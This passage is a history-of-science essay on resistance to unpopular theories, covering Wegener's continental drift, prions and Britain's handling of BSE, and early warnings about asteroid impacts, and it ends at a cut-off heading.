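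Wegener thought Greenland had separated from Europe during the recent ice ages, when it had done so tens of millions of years ago. He therefore expected it to be moving by about two metres a year, at least a hundred times too fast. An international survey of longitudes between 1925 and 1933 found no significant movement anywhere, because its instruments were far too crude to detect the real speed. Wegener's overestimate had given his opponents a test that his theory would fail even though the continents were moving. Some historians list the survey's result among the reasons that drift lost support.

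Wegener's manner did not help his case. In a 1922 review, the geologist Philip Lake complained that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* reprints part of the review.

### New York in 1926, and the people who carried on

An English translation of Wegener's book appeared in 1924, and two years later the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York. That year the Chicago geologist Rollin Chamberlin listed eighteen objections to Wegener's model, as Fano and Macchia recount in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*. Charles Schuchert, another severe critic, conceded at the symposium that the similarities across the Atlantic were well known and that they gave the idea its greatest support.

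Accounts differ on whether Wegener was in the audience. His attendance may not matter much, since Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, argues that historians have exaggerated the meeting's importance. American geologists had already discussed drift at length, and Newman thinks a 1928 volume that purported to contain the New York papers had far more influence. He thinks Schuchert and Bailey Willis completed the defeat of drift in 1932 with two coordinated articles. Willis's alternative was a set of narrow land bridges that rose from the ocean floor from time to time and sank again, though the only evidence for them was the fossils they were meant to explain.

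Meanwhile, a few people were improving the theory. The American geologist Frederick Wright saw that someone who knew the rocks of South Africa could test it by examining those of South America. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for Alexander du Toit, a leading specialist in South African geology, to make the trip. Du Toit found that some rock formations differed less across the Atlantic than within either continent. He concluded that the two coasts had once been no more than 400 to 800 kilometres apart, and published his results in 1927.

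In Britain, Arthur Holmes looked for the missing force and proposed that heat from radioactive materials keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating. Where a current rises under a continent and spreads out, it carries the two halves apart, and new ocean floor forms in the gap. The continents then don't have to plough through anything. Holmes presented this as a sketch that still needed proper physical calculations. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and one of drift's strongest opponents, admitted that Holmes had made the idea physically possible, though he still thought it very unlikely.

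Wegener died in Greenland in 1930 while leading an expedition. Du Toit published a longer defence of drift in 1937, but geologists rarely discussed the idea in the 1940s. Willis called it a fairy tale in the title of a 1944 article.

### The evidence that settled it

Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form. Between 1954 and 1960, geophysicists used this record to work out where the magnetic poles had been in the distant past, and got different answers from different continents. The answers agreed much better if they assumed the continents had moved.

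In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, spreads outwards and sinks back into the Earth at deep trenches. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews realised in 1963 that this could be tested. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so if Hess was right, the floor on either side of a ridge should carry matching magnetic stripes. By 1966 ships had found clear examples. Seismographs installed to detect nuclear tests showed that earthquakes cluster along the edges of large moving plates. *Predictive Networks and the Plate Tectonics Revolution* attributes the rapid acceptance of continental drift in the late 1960s to successful predictions of this kind.

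A survey of American geologists published in 1978, which Pellegrini cites, found that 22% had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87% by 1977. Wegener was right that the continents had moved, but his explanation of how they moved was wrong. Geologists eventually accepted plate tectonics, in which continents ride on plates that also include ocean floor.

### Why geologists rejected it

The lack of an adequate force made continental drift less credible, but it can't be the whole reason geologists rejected the theory. Holmes supplied a plausible mechanism by about 1930 without winning over the critics, and the critics accepted sunken land bridges with no mechanism for sinking them. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, also disagrees with the usual textbook account, that geologists rejected drift because Wegener had no mechanism. She rejects the idea that Wegener was ahead of his time as well.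 Geologists needed a new theory because contraction theory was failing and land bridges conflicted with isostasy.

Oreskes's own explanation, as Šešelja summarises it, is that Wegener broke the rules of American geology. American geologists thought a scientist should start from observations, preferably his own, and compare several possible explanations without committing to any of them. They called this the method of multiple working hypotheses. Wegener had searched other people's publications for support for his theory and announced that it was fundamentally correct.

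Drift also threatened some assumptions that scientists relied on in their work. American surveyors had based their calculations on a version of isostasy in which the crust reaches the same depth everywhere, but drift fitted better with a version in which mountains have deep roots. Geologists who used present-day animals and climates to interpret fossils feared they could no longer do so if the continents had moved.

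This explains why Americans were especially hostile, but not why they held Wegener to a standard they did not always meet themselves. Fano and Macchia point out that Rollin Chamberlin, whose father had popularised the method of multiple working hypotheses, mainly used his eighteen objections to defend his father's theory of the Earth. They add that the gravity data supporting one version of isostasy did not rule out the other.

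Newman blames a few powerful men who would not listen to foreigners, and argues that the papers against Wegener were too weak to justify rejecting every form of drift. This is compatible with Oreskes's account. Shared standards could explain why American geologists were initially suspicious, and the influence of Willis and Schuchert could explain why their suspicion turned into contempt.

Pellegrini looks for a deeper cause in two styles of thought, "fixism" and "mobilism", which he thinks have competed for centuries. Fixists look for stable structures, while mobilists expect everything to change. Fixism goes with belief in a separate creation of each species, and mobilism with evolution. In his view, drift won when mobilists took over university posts and trained a new generation, and no amount of evidence would have been enough without that. He cites studies showing that the geologists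 who accepted drift in the late 1960s were mostly young, and that those who had published more were less likely to accept it.

The theory of styles does not explain the timing well. Biologists accepted evolution in the nineteenth century, so it is unclear why geologists needed another hundred years to become mobilists. The two debates are also less alike than the theory implies, since George Gaylord Simpson, a leading evolutionary theorist, was a leading opponent of drift. Pellegrini's survey evidence is ambiguous. Recent converts and firm opponents were equally unfamiliar with the new research, which suggests that it did not decide the matter for them. But the geologists who knew the research well had accepted drift before 1970. The simplest reading is that the evidence persuaded the specialists and many others then took their word for it.

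Erik Weber and Dunja Šešelja replied to Pellegrini in 2020, arguing that geologists had rejected Wegener's theory mainly because it conflicted with accepted physics, and that Hess's theory, which they accepted in the 1960s, did not. Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, answered that Weber and Šešelja had assumed the scientists' reasons instead of investigating them. Distinguished scientists still opposed drift at a Royal Society meeting in 1964, two years after Hess's main paper, and in 1972 one critic collected 74 objections. Pellegrini is right that geologists did not accept Hess's theory at once. But we would expect this delay if they were waiting for tests, and the most impressive magnetic results came after the 1964 meeting.

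### Whether drift was worth working on

Historians and philosophers mostly agree that geologists were right not to accept Wegener's theory in the 1920s. In work published in 2012, Šešelja and Weber asked whether the field had good reason to pursue it anyway. They were asking whether anyone could reasonably say that nobody should have worked on drift, not which individuals should have.

Like Kitcher, Šešelja wants a field to have an alternative available. She borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors who must repair their ship at sea, and adds that if the ship may sink, they need another one ready.

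She and Weber call a theory worthy of pursuit "in a strong sense" if it meets three conditions:

- It offers significant explanations, especially of facts that its rivals explain badly or not at all.
- Its core ideas are at least as unified as those of its leading rival, and it is at least as well connected to established theories in other fields. If it falls short on either count, its supporters have a way to work on the gap.
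- It has a "programmatic character", meaning that its supporters can show how research could continue despite its major problems and eventually solve them.

A theory that meets all three is certainly worth pursuing, and one that doesn't may still be if it is strong enough in other ways. To remain worth pursuing, a theory also has to explain more over time or improve its plans for solving its problems.

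Drift easily met the first condition because of the fossils, matching rocks and ancient ice sheets. It met the second because it explained all of this evidence with one hypothesis, while its rivals had to propose land bridges or leave the evidence unexplained. Unlike contractionism, it was also compatible with isostasy.

The third condition is the hardest because the force that would move continents was missing. Šešelja and Weber draw here on Oreskes's history. By 1924 most geologists in Europe and North America accepted that a mobile layer lay beneath the crust. Scandinavia was still rising after losing the weight of its ice, which suggested that the material below could flow. Wegener estimated that the ocean crust was at most 5 kilometres thick, while continents extended about 100 kilometres down. A moving continent would therefore pass mostly through the mobile layer and have to break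 only the thin ocean crust. Jeffreys objected that earthquake waves travel through the Earth as if it were rigid. Wegener replied that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under slow pressure over millions of years. He had not proved any of this, but geologists could investigate it.

Wegener's answer to another objection shows how such a plan can work. Geologists had found what looked like glacial deposits near Boston, which his map placed in the tropics when the deposits were thought to have formed. He replied that nearly all the other evidence pointed to a warm climate there, so the deposits were probably not glacial, and he and a colleague later questioned their age too. Geologists have since concluded that the deposits are more than 200 million years older than people then thought, so they no longer conflict with his map.

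The case for drift also grew. Du Toit did his fieldwork and Holmes proposed his convection currents in the 1920s, and in the 1930s gravity measurements at sea favoured the version of isostasy that suited drift. William Bowie, a permanentist who had organised some of this research, wrote in 1936 that Wegener's hypothesis was "something that should be looked into".

Šešelja and Weber conclude that it was rational for geologists to reject Wegener's theory as a belief but irrational to reject it as a subject for research. They answer the objection that American geologists had different standards by arguing that the method of multiple working hypotheses should have made those geologists more willing to keep considering drift. Many of drift's supporters, including Holmes, asked only that people treat it as a working hypothesis, so critics who replied that it was unproven were not necessarily disagreeing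 with them.

This is a convincing case that drift deserved some researchers, but the test has weaknesses. Šešelja deliberately leaves terms such as "scientific explanation" undefined, so opponents could apply the same conditions and get a different result. She and Weber did not apply the test to the two rival theories, and they say that both might have passed. A test that most serious theories pass is of limited use to a funder. The growth requirement also disadvantages neglected ideas. Drift stopped growing in the 1940s, when hardly anyone was working on it, and a strict judge could have counted that against it.

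Fano and Macchia argue that geologists in the 1930s could rationally have accepted drift. They give drift an initial probability of 5% and adjust it for six kinds of evidence, estimating how likely each would be if drift were true and if it were false. The evidence from climates, fossils and rocks multiplies the odds by nine in each case. The fit of the coastlines raises the odds slightly, while the lack of any measured movement and the American gravity data lower them. The final probability is 81%.

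Fano and Macchia say that small changes to their starting figures make little difference, but the calculation depends heavily on counting the fossils and the rocks as independent evidence. A contractionist could explain both with the same sunken continent, and if they count as one piece of evidence, the result falls to 32%. This dispute hardly affects the decision whether to do research, because even at the initial 5%, Kitcher's model would put about 20 of 100 geologists on drift if the rival had the other 95% and *k* were 0.05. Fano and Macchia make the more modest recommendation that science policy should give minimal support to heretical research.

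### What the delay cost

About fifty years passed between Wegener's lecture and the acceptance of moving continents, but hostility caused only part of the delay. The decisive evidence came from surveys of the ocean floor and networks of seismographs, and Cold War governments paid for much of this work. More open-minded geologists in 1926 could not have produced that evidence, but they could have followed up du Toit's comparisons and asked physicists to work on Holmes's currents. This might have brought the answer forward by ten or twenty years, though any such figure is a guess.

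Geologists reviewed Wegener's book, held a symposium on drift, and paid for a field test that turned out in his favour. They failed after the test, when the good result should have persuaded more people to work on the idea. Schuchert was still mocking "the Wegener sliding circus" in 1931.

Rejecting continental drift mostly held back knowledge. Geologists spent decades on unproductive theories of mountain building, and some practical uses of drift came late. Arthur Wade, an oil geologist, was already using drift to explain the structure of New Guinea, work that could help find oil.

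Wegener's case bears on how a field should divide its researchers among competing theories, but not on when anyone should take precautions, because he did not warn of any danger and geologists' beliefs could not affect how the continents moved. The case is also a poor basis for praising dissent in general. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* criticises the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who used drift in her account of scientific consensus, for overlooking how people have used dissent as a political tool, for example to challenge the evidence that tobacco causes cancer.

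## Prions and mad cow disease

In the 1980s and 1990s, scientists argued over two unpopular claims about the same family of fatal brain diseases. Stanley Prusiner, a neurologist in San Francisco, proposed that a protein with no genes could cause an infection. Unlike his theory, the other claim was a warning that people could catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, by eating beef. Both claims turned out to be right, but the people who made them fared very differently. Prusiner's critics responded with experiments, and he won a Nobel Prize. The best-known scientist who warned about beef had done no experiments on BSE, and members of Parliament asked the chief medical officer to look into his sanity.

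### Why an infectious protein seemed impossible

Prion diseases include scrapie in sheep, Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in people, and kuru, which the Fore people of New Guinea caught by eating their dead. Each leaves the brain full of microscopic holes. In the 1960s researchers showed that kuru and CJD were infectious by injecting patients' brain tissue into chimpanzees, which developed the diseases. Most scientists blamed a "slow virus" that took years to cause symptoms. In *Prions*, his published Nobel lecture, Prusiner (1998) recalls being puzzled in 1972 that a patient dying of CJD had no fever and that her immune system showed no sign of fighting a virus.

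When an infection spreads through a body, a few particles become billions, so something has to carry the instructions for making more. In every organism and virus that biologists had examined, nucleic acid (DNA or RNA) carried them. Cells build proteins by following those instructions, and nobody knew of a protein that could copy itself. Prusiner concedes that his critics had a strong case. They had more than thirty years of evidence about nucleic acids, whereas the scientists who once doubted that genes consist of DNA had little more than a feeling that protein was the better candidate.

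The first serious evidence against a virus came from radiation experiments. In London in the 1960s, Tikvah Alper and her colleagues irradiated tissue infected with scrapie and measured how much infectivity survived. Radiation is more likely to hit a large molecule than a small one, so researchers can estimate a target's size from the dose needed to inactivate it. If the hits are random, a dose that averages one damaging hit per particle leaves about 37% of the particles unharmed. For scrapie, the dose that left 37% of the infectivity was so high that the target seemed much too small to be a virus. In 1967 Alper's group added that ultraviolet light at a wavelength that nucleic acids absorb strongly had hardly any effect. According to *Viroids, Satellite RNAs and Prions*, Raymond Latarjet and colleagues found that the pattern of wavelengths that inactivated scrapie looked more like that of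 a protein.

Also in 1967, the mathematician John Griffith suggested how a protein could spread without genes. *Human prion diseases and the prion protein* describes this as the first statement of the theory that Prusiner later made famous. In one of Griffith's schemes, the animal's cells already make the protein in a harmless form. A molecule in the harmful form causes harmless ones to change shape and match it, and those then change others. The infection needs no genes of its own because it multiplies by converting protein the body already has.

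None of this ruled out a virus. According to *Kuru*, a memoir of research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), scientists there confirmed and extended the radiation results but warned that the size estimates were probably too small. Robert Rohwer, also at the NIH, later found that boiling destroys most of the infectivity, and that the agent's reputation for surviving heat came from a very small resistant fraction. The plant pathologist Theodor Diener, who had discovered viroids, naked loops of RNA far smaller than any virus, suggested that the scrapie agent might be something similar. In *Of Viroids and Prions* he describes his surprise that scrapie researchers apparently didn't know of viroids.

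### Prusiner's evidence

Prusiner set out to purify the scrapie agent and expected to find a small virus. His main obstacle was the test for infectivity, which required injecting different dilutions of each sample into about 60 mice and waiting a year to see which fell ill. Prusiner's group switched to hamsters, which fell ill about 70 days after a strong dose. More infectious samples made the animals sick sooner, so the researchers could work out how infectious a sample was from how long the animals took to fall ill, using only four hamsters. Prusiner estimates that this made the research nearly 100 times faster.

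His group could now tell which steps of a purification kept the infectivity and which lost it. They removed more than 98% of the other proteins and nucleic acids, then treated what was left in different ways. Enzymes that digest proteins reduced the infectivity, as did urea and other chemicals that unfold or alter proteins. Four kinds of treatment that damage nucleic acids did not reduce it. Prusiner published these results in 1982 and called the agent a "prion", from "proteinaceous" and "infectious".

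Prusiner's original definition of prions was fairly cautious. It described them as infectious protein particles that resist treatments that alter nucleic acids, which left room for a small, well-protected piece of nucleic acid. Many virologists were still incredulous, and Prusiner remembers an "irate reaction" to the word itself. Diener behaved better, even though his own hypothesis was at stake. He joined Prusiner that year in comparing viroids with the scrapie agent, and they showed that treatments that destroyed one tended to spare the other.

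Prusiner had nearly lost the means to do this work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which had supported him since 1976, told him it would not renew his funding, and his permanent post at the university was in doubt. *Stanley B. Prusiner, M.D.*, a profile by the American Association of Immunologists, credits the 1982 paper with saving his post. *Stanley Ben Prusiner*, an encyclopedia entry, says that the university denied him tenure, but that the crisis was short and he found new money from the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and the Sherman Fairchild Foundation. He also had public money from NINDS, the NIH's neurology institute, which had supported him since 1975.

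A scientist who depended on one funder might have had to stop. It also helped that the NIH began funding Prusiner seven years before he used the word "prion". He was looking for the cause of scrapie, which scrapie researchers wanted to know whatever their theory, and his work to purify it would have been just as useful if he had found a virus. Funders can support an unpopular idea fairly easily when the experiments that test it are worth doing even if the idea is wrong.

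### How the critics made the tests harder

The obvious objection to the 1982 paper was that Prusiner had missed a nucleic acid too small or too well protected for his treatments to reach. According to the AAI profile, the controversy drove him to search harder for a nucleic acid that would prove him wrong, but he never found one.

The next test was whether the infectious particles contained the protein's gene. If they did, they would be some kind of virus after all. In 1985 Prusiner and the Zurich biologist Charles Weissmann found the gene in the host animal's own DNA, and *RNA as the stone guest of protein aggregation* notes that the infectious material lacked it. Healthy and infected animals make the protein from the same gene, so the difference between the normal and abnormal forms had to arise after the cell had made the protein, most likely in how it folded, as Griffith's scheme required.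 But the discovery also gave the sceptics a better argument, because if healthy brains contain the protein, the abnormal form might be damage that a virus leaves behind.

The two views made opposite predictions about an animal without the protein. It should still fall ill if the abnormal form is only damage, but not if the infection works by converting normal protein, because it would have none to convert. Weissmann's laboratory bred mice without the gene for the protein and injected them with scrapie. It reported in 1993 that they had no symptoms after 13 months, while ordinary mice injected with scrapie died within six months. Mice with one copy of the gene instead of two took longer than usual to fall ill. *Goats naturally devoid of PrPC are resistant to scrapie* (Salvesen, Espenes and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test without genetic engineering. Twelve Norwegian dairy goats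 were injected with scrapie, and the four that had inherited a natural mutation blocking the protein resisted it.

These results showed that the protein was essential, but a virus that needed the protein to enter cells would have produced the same results. Sceptics could also point to scrapie's strains, which differ in how long they take to kill and which parts of the brain they damage. These differences persist when researchers pass the disease through genetically identical mice. If the agent were a virus, mutations would easily explain the strains. Prusiner had to argue that one protein can fold into several harmful shapes and that each shape reproduces itself.

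The most awkward result for Stanley Prusiner came from France in 1997, the year he received the Nobel Prize. Corinne Lasmézas and colleagues injected mice with brain tissue from cattle with BSE. All the mice developed a neurological disease, but more than half had no detectable abnormal prion protein. In these cases, the protein appeared only as the researchers passed the disease from mouse to mouse. They suggested that an unidentified agent was transmitting BSE, and that the abnormal protein helped the agent adapt to a new species.

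How damaging this was depends on how laboratories detect the abnormal protein. They usually add an enzyme that digests the normal form, then check for what remains. If the enzyme also digests the abnormal form, the test will miss it. *Protease resistance of infectious prions is suppressed by removal of a single atom* describes mice with a slightly altered prion protein that were dying of scrapie even though the enzyme digested almost all the prion protein in samples of their brains. The altered protein was artificial, so this result can't prove what happened in the French mice, but it shows that a mouse can have a fatal prion disease while the standard test detects almost no abnormal protein.

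The best answer to the sceptics was to make the protein from scratch and infect an animal with it. Many attempts failed. In 2004 Giuseppe Legname, Ilia Baskakov and colleagues grew the protein in bacteria, turned it into fibres using simple chemicals, and used the fibres to give mice a prion disease. *Modeling PrPSc Generation Through Deformed Templating* says this changed the field and stresses that the material contained no nucleic acid. Critics objected that the mice made abnormally large amounts of prion protein and might have fallen ill anyway. In 2010 another group infected ordinary mice, but it had used RNA to help the protein fold, which did little to reassure people who suspected that nucleic acid was involved. Two years later researchers did the same with a fat molecule in place of the RNA.

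The Royal Society dates the beginning of acceptance of the prion theory to the early 1990s, so most biologists did not wait for the final experiments. The critics were wrong about the main question but useful, because almost every experiment that now makes the theory convincing answers an objection one of them raised. Their resistance also did the public little harm, since officials deciding what to do about infected cattle needed to know whether the agent could infect people, not whether it was a protein or a virus.

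### The "remote" risk from beef

British government vets identified BSE in November 1986. Cattle were catching it from meat and bone meal, a feed supplement that contained the remains of other cattle. In July 1988 the government banned such feed for cattle and sheep. It also asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party on the risks. None of the four members was a specialist in diseases like BSE.

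Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that the risk to people appeared "remote", mainly because BSE seemed to be the cattle form of scrapie, and people had eaten sheep for two centuries or more without any sign of catching scrapie. The group thought cattle would probably be a "dead-end host", meaning that the disease would go no further, but added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this was wrong.

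The comparison was reasonable but fragile, because even if BSE had begun as scrapie, the agent might have changed when it entered cattle, and nobody had two centuries of experience with the new version. Events soon weakened the case. Times Higher Education's *MAFF hears what it wants to hear* criticized Southwood's group for forecasting 17,000 to 20,000 cattle cases in total, when the actual number had already reached 160,000. In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat had died of a similar disease. No cat had been known to catch scrapie, so BSE could evidently infect animals that scrapie did not. Prusiner lists cats and several species of zoo antelope among the animals that caught prion diseases from contaminated feed or cattle tissue.

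The BSE Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, examined the government's response up to March 1996 and reported in October 2000. It found that ministers and officials had kept citing the Southwood report as if it were scientifically conclusive, repeating the word "remote" without the report's caveats. The report, a provisional opinion from four people in 1989, became the basis for years of public statements that beef was safe.

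The inquiry concluded that officials had believed what they told the public. It asked more than 270 witnesses about their own diets, to see whether people who reassured the public had privately taken more care. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed his four-year-old daughter a burger to calm the public, and he was probably sincere. Officials were so afraid of an irrational scare that they made reassurance their priority, which the inquiry judged a mistake. When the government announced on 20 March 1996 that BSE had probably infected ten people, the public felt betrayed.

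### Precautions without belief

The government had nevertheless taken precautions. From November 1989 it banned the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, including the brain and spinal cord, from human food in England and Wales. The ban went further than the advice of Southwood's group, which had recommended keeping such organs out of baby food only. The government also spent more than £60 million on research during the period the inquiry covered. Britain had therefore taken three of the steps of engagement described earlier before anyone knew of a human case, by commissioning an assessment, paying for tests and changing policy.

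But the government played down the ban's importance for public health, and enforcement was loose. Slaughterhouse workers had to remove the whole spinal cord from each carcass, but some left pieces behind, and manufacturers used machines to strip the last scraps of meat from backbones for cheap products. In 1995, nearly six years after the ban began, government vets made unannounced visits to slaughterhouses and found widespread failures, including carcasses with pieces of cord still attached. The government stopped the recovery of meat from backbones that December.

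The feed ban had a similar problem. Mills could still use cattle remains in feed for pigs and poultry, and traces got into cattle feed made with the same equipment. Officials assumed that these traces did not matter, but a peppercorn-sized piece of infected tissue is enough to infect a cow. Tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban developed BSE.

Disbelief and carelessness were connected, and the inquiry said so. Its view was that the measures were sensible but that people who thought BSE harmless to humans had applied them with less rigour. The formula for deciding when a precaution pays, *pL* > *C*, helps to explain why. It assumes that the precaution works perfectly. If it prevents only a share *s* of the loss, the condition becomes

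*spL* > *C*.

Suppose that unrestricted sale of infected offal would kill 10,000 people if BSE can infect humans, and that extra inspectors would raise *s* from 0.7 to 0.9. An official who puts *p* at 5% expects the inspectors to save 100 lives. One who puts it at 0.01% expects them to save a fifth of a life, and will probably spend the money elsewhere. A minister who thinks the risk is remote can still order a precaution, but hundreds of inspectors and slaughterhouse workers have to carry it out. They will act as if there is no danger if the minister keeps telling them so.

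Nobody knows how many deaths this carelessness caused. Many victims may have eaten infected meat before the ban, and a poorly enforced ban was much better than none. The government deserves some credit for acting on a risk it did not believe in. It would have done better to say in 1989 that the danger was unlikely but serious, as the Southwood report did, and to have slaughterhouses run on that basis.

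### The people who warned

Tim Holt, a newly qualified doctor, was one of the first to warn of a danger to humans, in the British Medical Journal in 1988. According to Times Higher Education, his paper was the first of its kind in the medical literature. Stephen Dealler, a medical microbiologist, also raised the alarm. In the BBC's *Government urged 'to listen' to experts*, he said that scientists who did so were "just not listened to". Richard Lacey, professor of clinical microbiology at Leeds, was the most famous of those who gave warnings. He stopped eating beef in 1989 and in 1990 called for the slaughter of six million cattle, about half the national herd.

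Lacey's many predictions varied widely. In 1991 he forecast 1,500 to 9,000 cases of CJD a year, according to The Independent's *Mad about bad food*. In April 1996 he told Hodges (1996), in *Uncowed bearer of bad news*, that there could be "hundreds, if not thousands" of cases. Later that year he told The Independent that the most likely peak was 50,000 people a year, with half a million over 20 years, and he also mentioned a possible five million. NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), the official count from the national surveillance unit in Edinburgh, lists 178 UK deaths from variant CJD, the human form of BSE, up to February 2025. Pathologists had confirmed 123 of the cases, the other 55 were probable, and no known patient was still alive.

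| Lacey's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| People can catch BSE from beef | True |
| The first human cases would come in 1996 | Three people died in 1995 and ten in 1996 |
| There would be 1,500 to 9,000 cases a year | Deaths peaked at 28, in 2000 |
| Half a million people would fall victim over 20 years | 178 died in 30 years |
| Cows can pass BSE to their calves | A government trial found some support, but the effect was too weak to sustain the epidemic |
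| BSE would become endemic in British cattle | It almost disappeared |

The claim about 1996 rests on Lacey's own account, given after the event. His claim about calves had better support. The government's trial found that the calves of infected mothers died at three times the rate of other calves, and Lacey had argued for such a link since 1994 against the ministry and most BSE scientists. He then went too far and concluded that the disease was permanent. BSE is now so rare that one infected cow in Scotland was news in August 2026 (Philip Case, 2026, *Classical BSE case confirmed in Dumfries and Galloway*).

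Lacey was therefore right about the most important question, on which the government was wrong, but his central forecast was about 2,800 times too high. That error was more excusable in 1996, when nobody knew how long the disease took to develop, than it looks now. In 2000 the epidemiologists Azra Ghani, Neil Ferguson and colleagues calculated that the deaths so far were compatible with a final total of 63 to 136,000. Lacey's mistake was to call a figure above even the top of this range the most likely one. There may also be more infections than the deaths suggest. In 2013 researchers reported finding abnormal prion protein in 16 of some 32,000 stored appendixes, or about one in 2,000. Most of these carriers may never fall ill.

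Lacey's opponents attacked him personally as well as his numbers. In 1990 the House of Commons Agriculture Committee said he tended to "extrapolate sensational conclusions from incomplete evidence", according to Martyn Kelly's interview with him. That criticism was fair, but the committee's chairman also accused him of "losing touch completely with the real world". The Times called him a terrorist, and a Conservative MP called him a bogus professor. Peter Behan, a Glasgow neurologist, gave a better assessment. He thought Lacey had overestimated the danger, and said he might be "wrong in the specifics but right in principle".

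The BSE Inquiry concluded that derision had driven dissident scientists to the media and towards exaggeration. Scientists who cannot get a serious reply from officials may well turn to reporters, who prefer large numbers. I think this explains only part of Lacey's behaviour, because he was already often in newspapers and on television before he took up BSE. The Independent reports that during an earlier food scare, a newspaper announced, before he and Dealler had any results, that they had found dangerous bacteria in chilled meals. Dealler wanted to issue a denial, but Lacey told him he had better go and find some.

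Lacey's critics also complained that he had never done research of his own on BSE. He agreed, and said he did not want to inject and kill animals, but he told Hodges that the agriculture ministry had a total monopoly on infected carcasses anyway. Some of the ministry's own scientists felt restricted too. Ian McGill, who had worked there, told the BBC that "certain questions" were off limits. Prusiner and his critics had been able to test each other's claims because many laboratories kept infected mice or hamsters. In Britain, the department that was defending the safety of beef controlled much of the evidence about it. The more than £60 million of research might have done more to settle the dispute if outsiders had been able to take part.

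### The organophosphate theory

Mark Purdey, an organic dairy farmer in Somerset, had a different explanation for BSE. In the 1980s the government required many farmers to treat cattle for warble fly, a parasite that lives under the skin. One common treatment was phosmet, an organophosphate insecticide that farmers poured along the animal's back. Organophosphates are poisonous to nerves. Purdey thought that high doses of phosmet, applied so close to the spinal cord, had altered the cattle's prion protein and caused the disease. He read widely, found a few sympathetic scientists and published his theory in journals.

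The theory was worth investigating because Britain had used phosmet at unusually high doses and had by far the most BSE. A chemical that changed the shape of a protein would also have fitted well with Prusiner's work, and the theory was cheap to investigate. In 1998 researchers at a London laboratory reported that phosmet increased the amount of prion protein on the surface of cultured nerve cells. This made the theory slightly more plausible, but the chemical had not turned the protein into its harmful form, and nobody showed that it could make an animal's brain infectious.

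The evidence for contaminated feed was much better. Researchers could give cattle BSE by feeding them small amounts of infected brain, without any insecticide. The disease became much rarer among animals born after the government tightened the rules on feed. Purdey's theory also did not easily explain the disease in the zoo antelopes, which had eaten the feed but had not received the warble fly treatment. The BSE Inquiry rejected his theory that organophosphates caused BSE, but left open the possibility that they make cattle more susceptible.

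Purdey and Lacey were both outsiders who accused the agriculture ministry of protecting its own interests. An official who judged them by their manner or credentials might have dismissed Purdey, a farmer with no scientific post, and listened to Lacey, a professor. That would have been the right choice, but the evidence was a better reason for it. Scientists had already collected evidence about feed that contradicted Purdey's theory, while in 1990 the only argument against Lacey's main claim was an analogy with sheep.

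Scientists still do not know where the first case of BSE came from. The inquiry thought ordinary scrapie was an implausible cause, but Adam's *BSE origins remain obscure, but the epidemic is clearer* reports that an official review by the zoologist Gabriel Horn restored it as a possible one in July 2001. Even if BSE did come from scrapie, the original comparison between the two diseases was wrong about whom BSE could infect.

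## Asteroid impacts

In the 1980s a few astronomers began warning that an asteroid could hit the Earth and destroy civilisation. Like the scientists who warned about beef, they were predicting a disaster that nobody had seen, and people laughed at them. But anyone with a good enough telescope could look for the asteroids without relying on a ministry for evidence, and craters on the Moon show how often large objects strike in the Earth's neighbourhood. By 1998 NASA had made finding these asteroids an official goal.

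### The dinosaurs and the Snowmass workshop

In 1932 astronomers discovered the first asteroid known to cross the Earth's orbit, and within ten years a Harvard astronomer, Fletcher Watson, had written about the danger of a collision. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) lists several eminent scientists who made similar remarks over the next three decades, to little effect. Clark Chapman, an asteroid researcher, was one of the main people giving this warning, so his history is an insider's account.

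In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth and killed off the dinosaurs, which gave people a reason to pay attention to asteroid impacts. At Gubbio in Italy they had found a thin layer of clay, about 65 million years old, with far more iridium than usual, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea, but in 1991 geologists identified a huge buried crater at Chicxulub in Mexico as the likely site.

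NASA's advisers had independently suggested a study of the danger to people. In July 1981 the agency brought astronomers, geologists, engineers and military experts to Snowmass, Colorado, under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker. Chapman and Morrison later reported in *Risk to Civilization* that some participants put the chance of an impact destroying civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 a year. The group drafted 90 pages, but NASA never released them. Some people suspected that the agency was nervous about the discussion of nuclear bombs. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

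Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, submitted a summary titled *Risk to Civilization* to a 1988 conference on mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it at first, partly because they feared that raising a modern danger would distort the discussion of ancient ones. After an appeal, they let the two men present a poster but not give a talk.

### The giggle factor

Anyone who warned about asteroid impacts sounded alarmist, a problem astronomers called the "giggle factor". Columnists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle when he expressed concern about impacts in a speech. *Science* declined to send Chapman and Morrison's main paper to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994.

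In 1990 a House committee told NASA to hold one workshop on finding dangerous asteroids and another on stopping them. David Morrison chaired the first, which produced NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* in 1992. It proposed six telescopes that would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids larger than one kilometre within 25 years. They would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, or $300 million in all. NASA estimated that the same census would take several centuries at the rate astronomers were then finding such asteroids.

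NASA did as little as it could with the plan. Wesley Huntress, who ran its space science programme, saw the work as competition for basic research. In 1992 the agency offered $1.5 million for searches, but less than $500,000 was left when it awarded the money a year later. Private donors filled some of the gap, and in 1998 they were still paying most of the costs of Spacewatch, a search programme in Arizona.

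### The weapons laboratories

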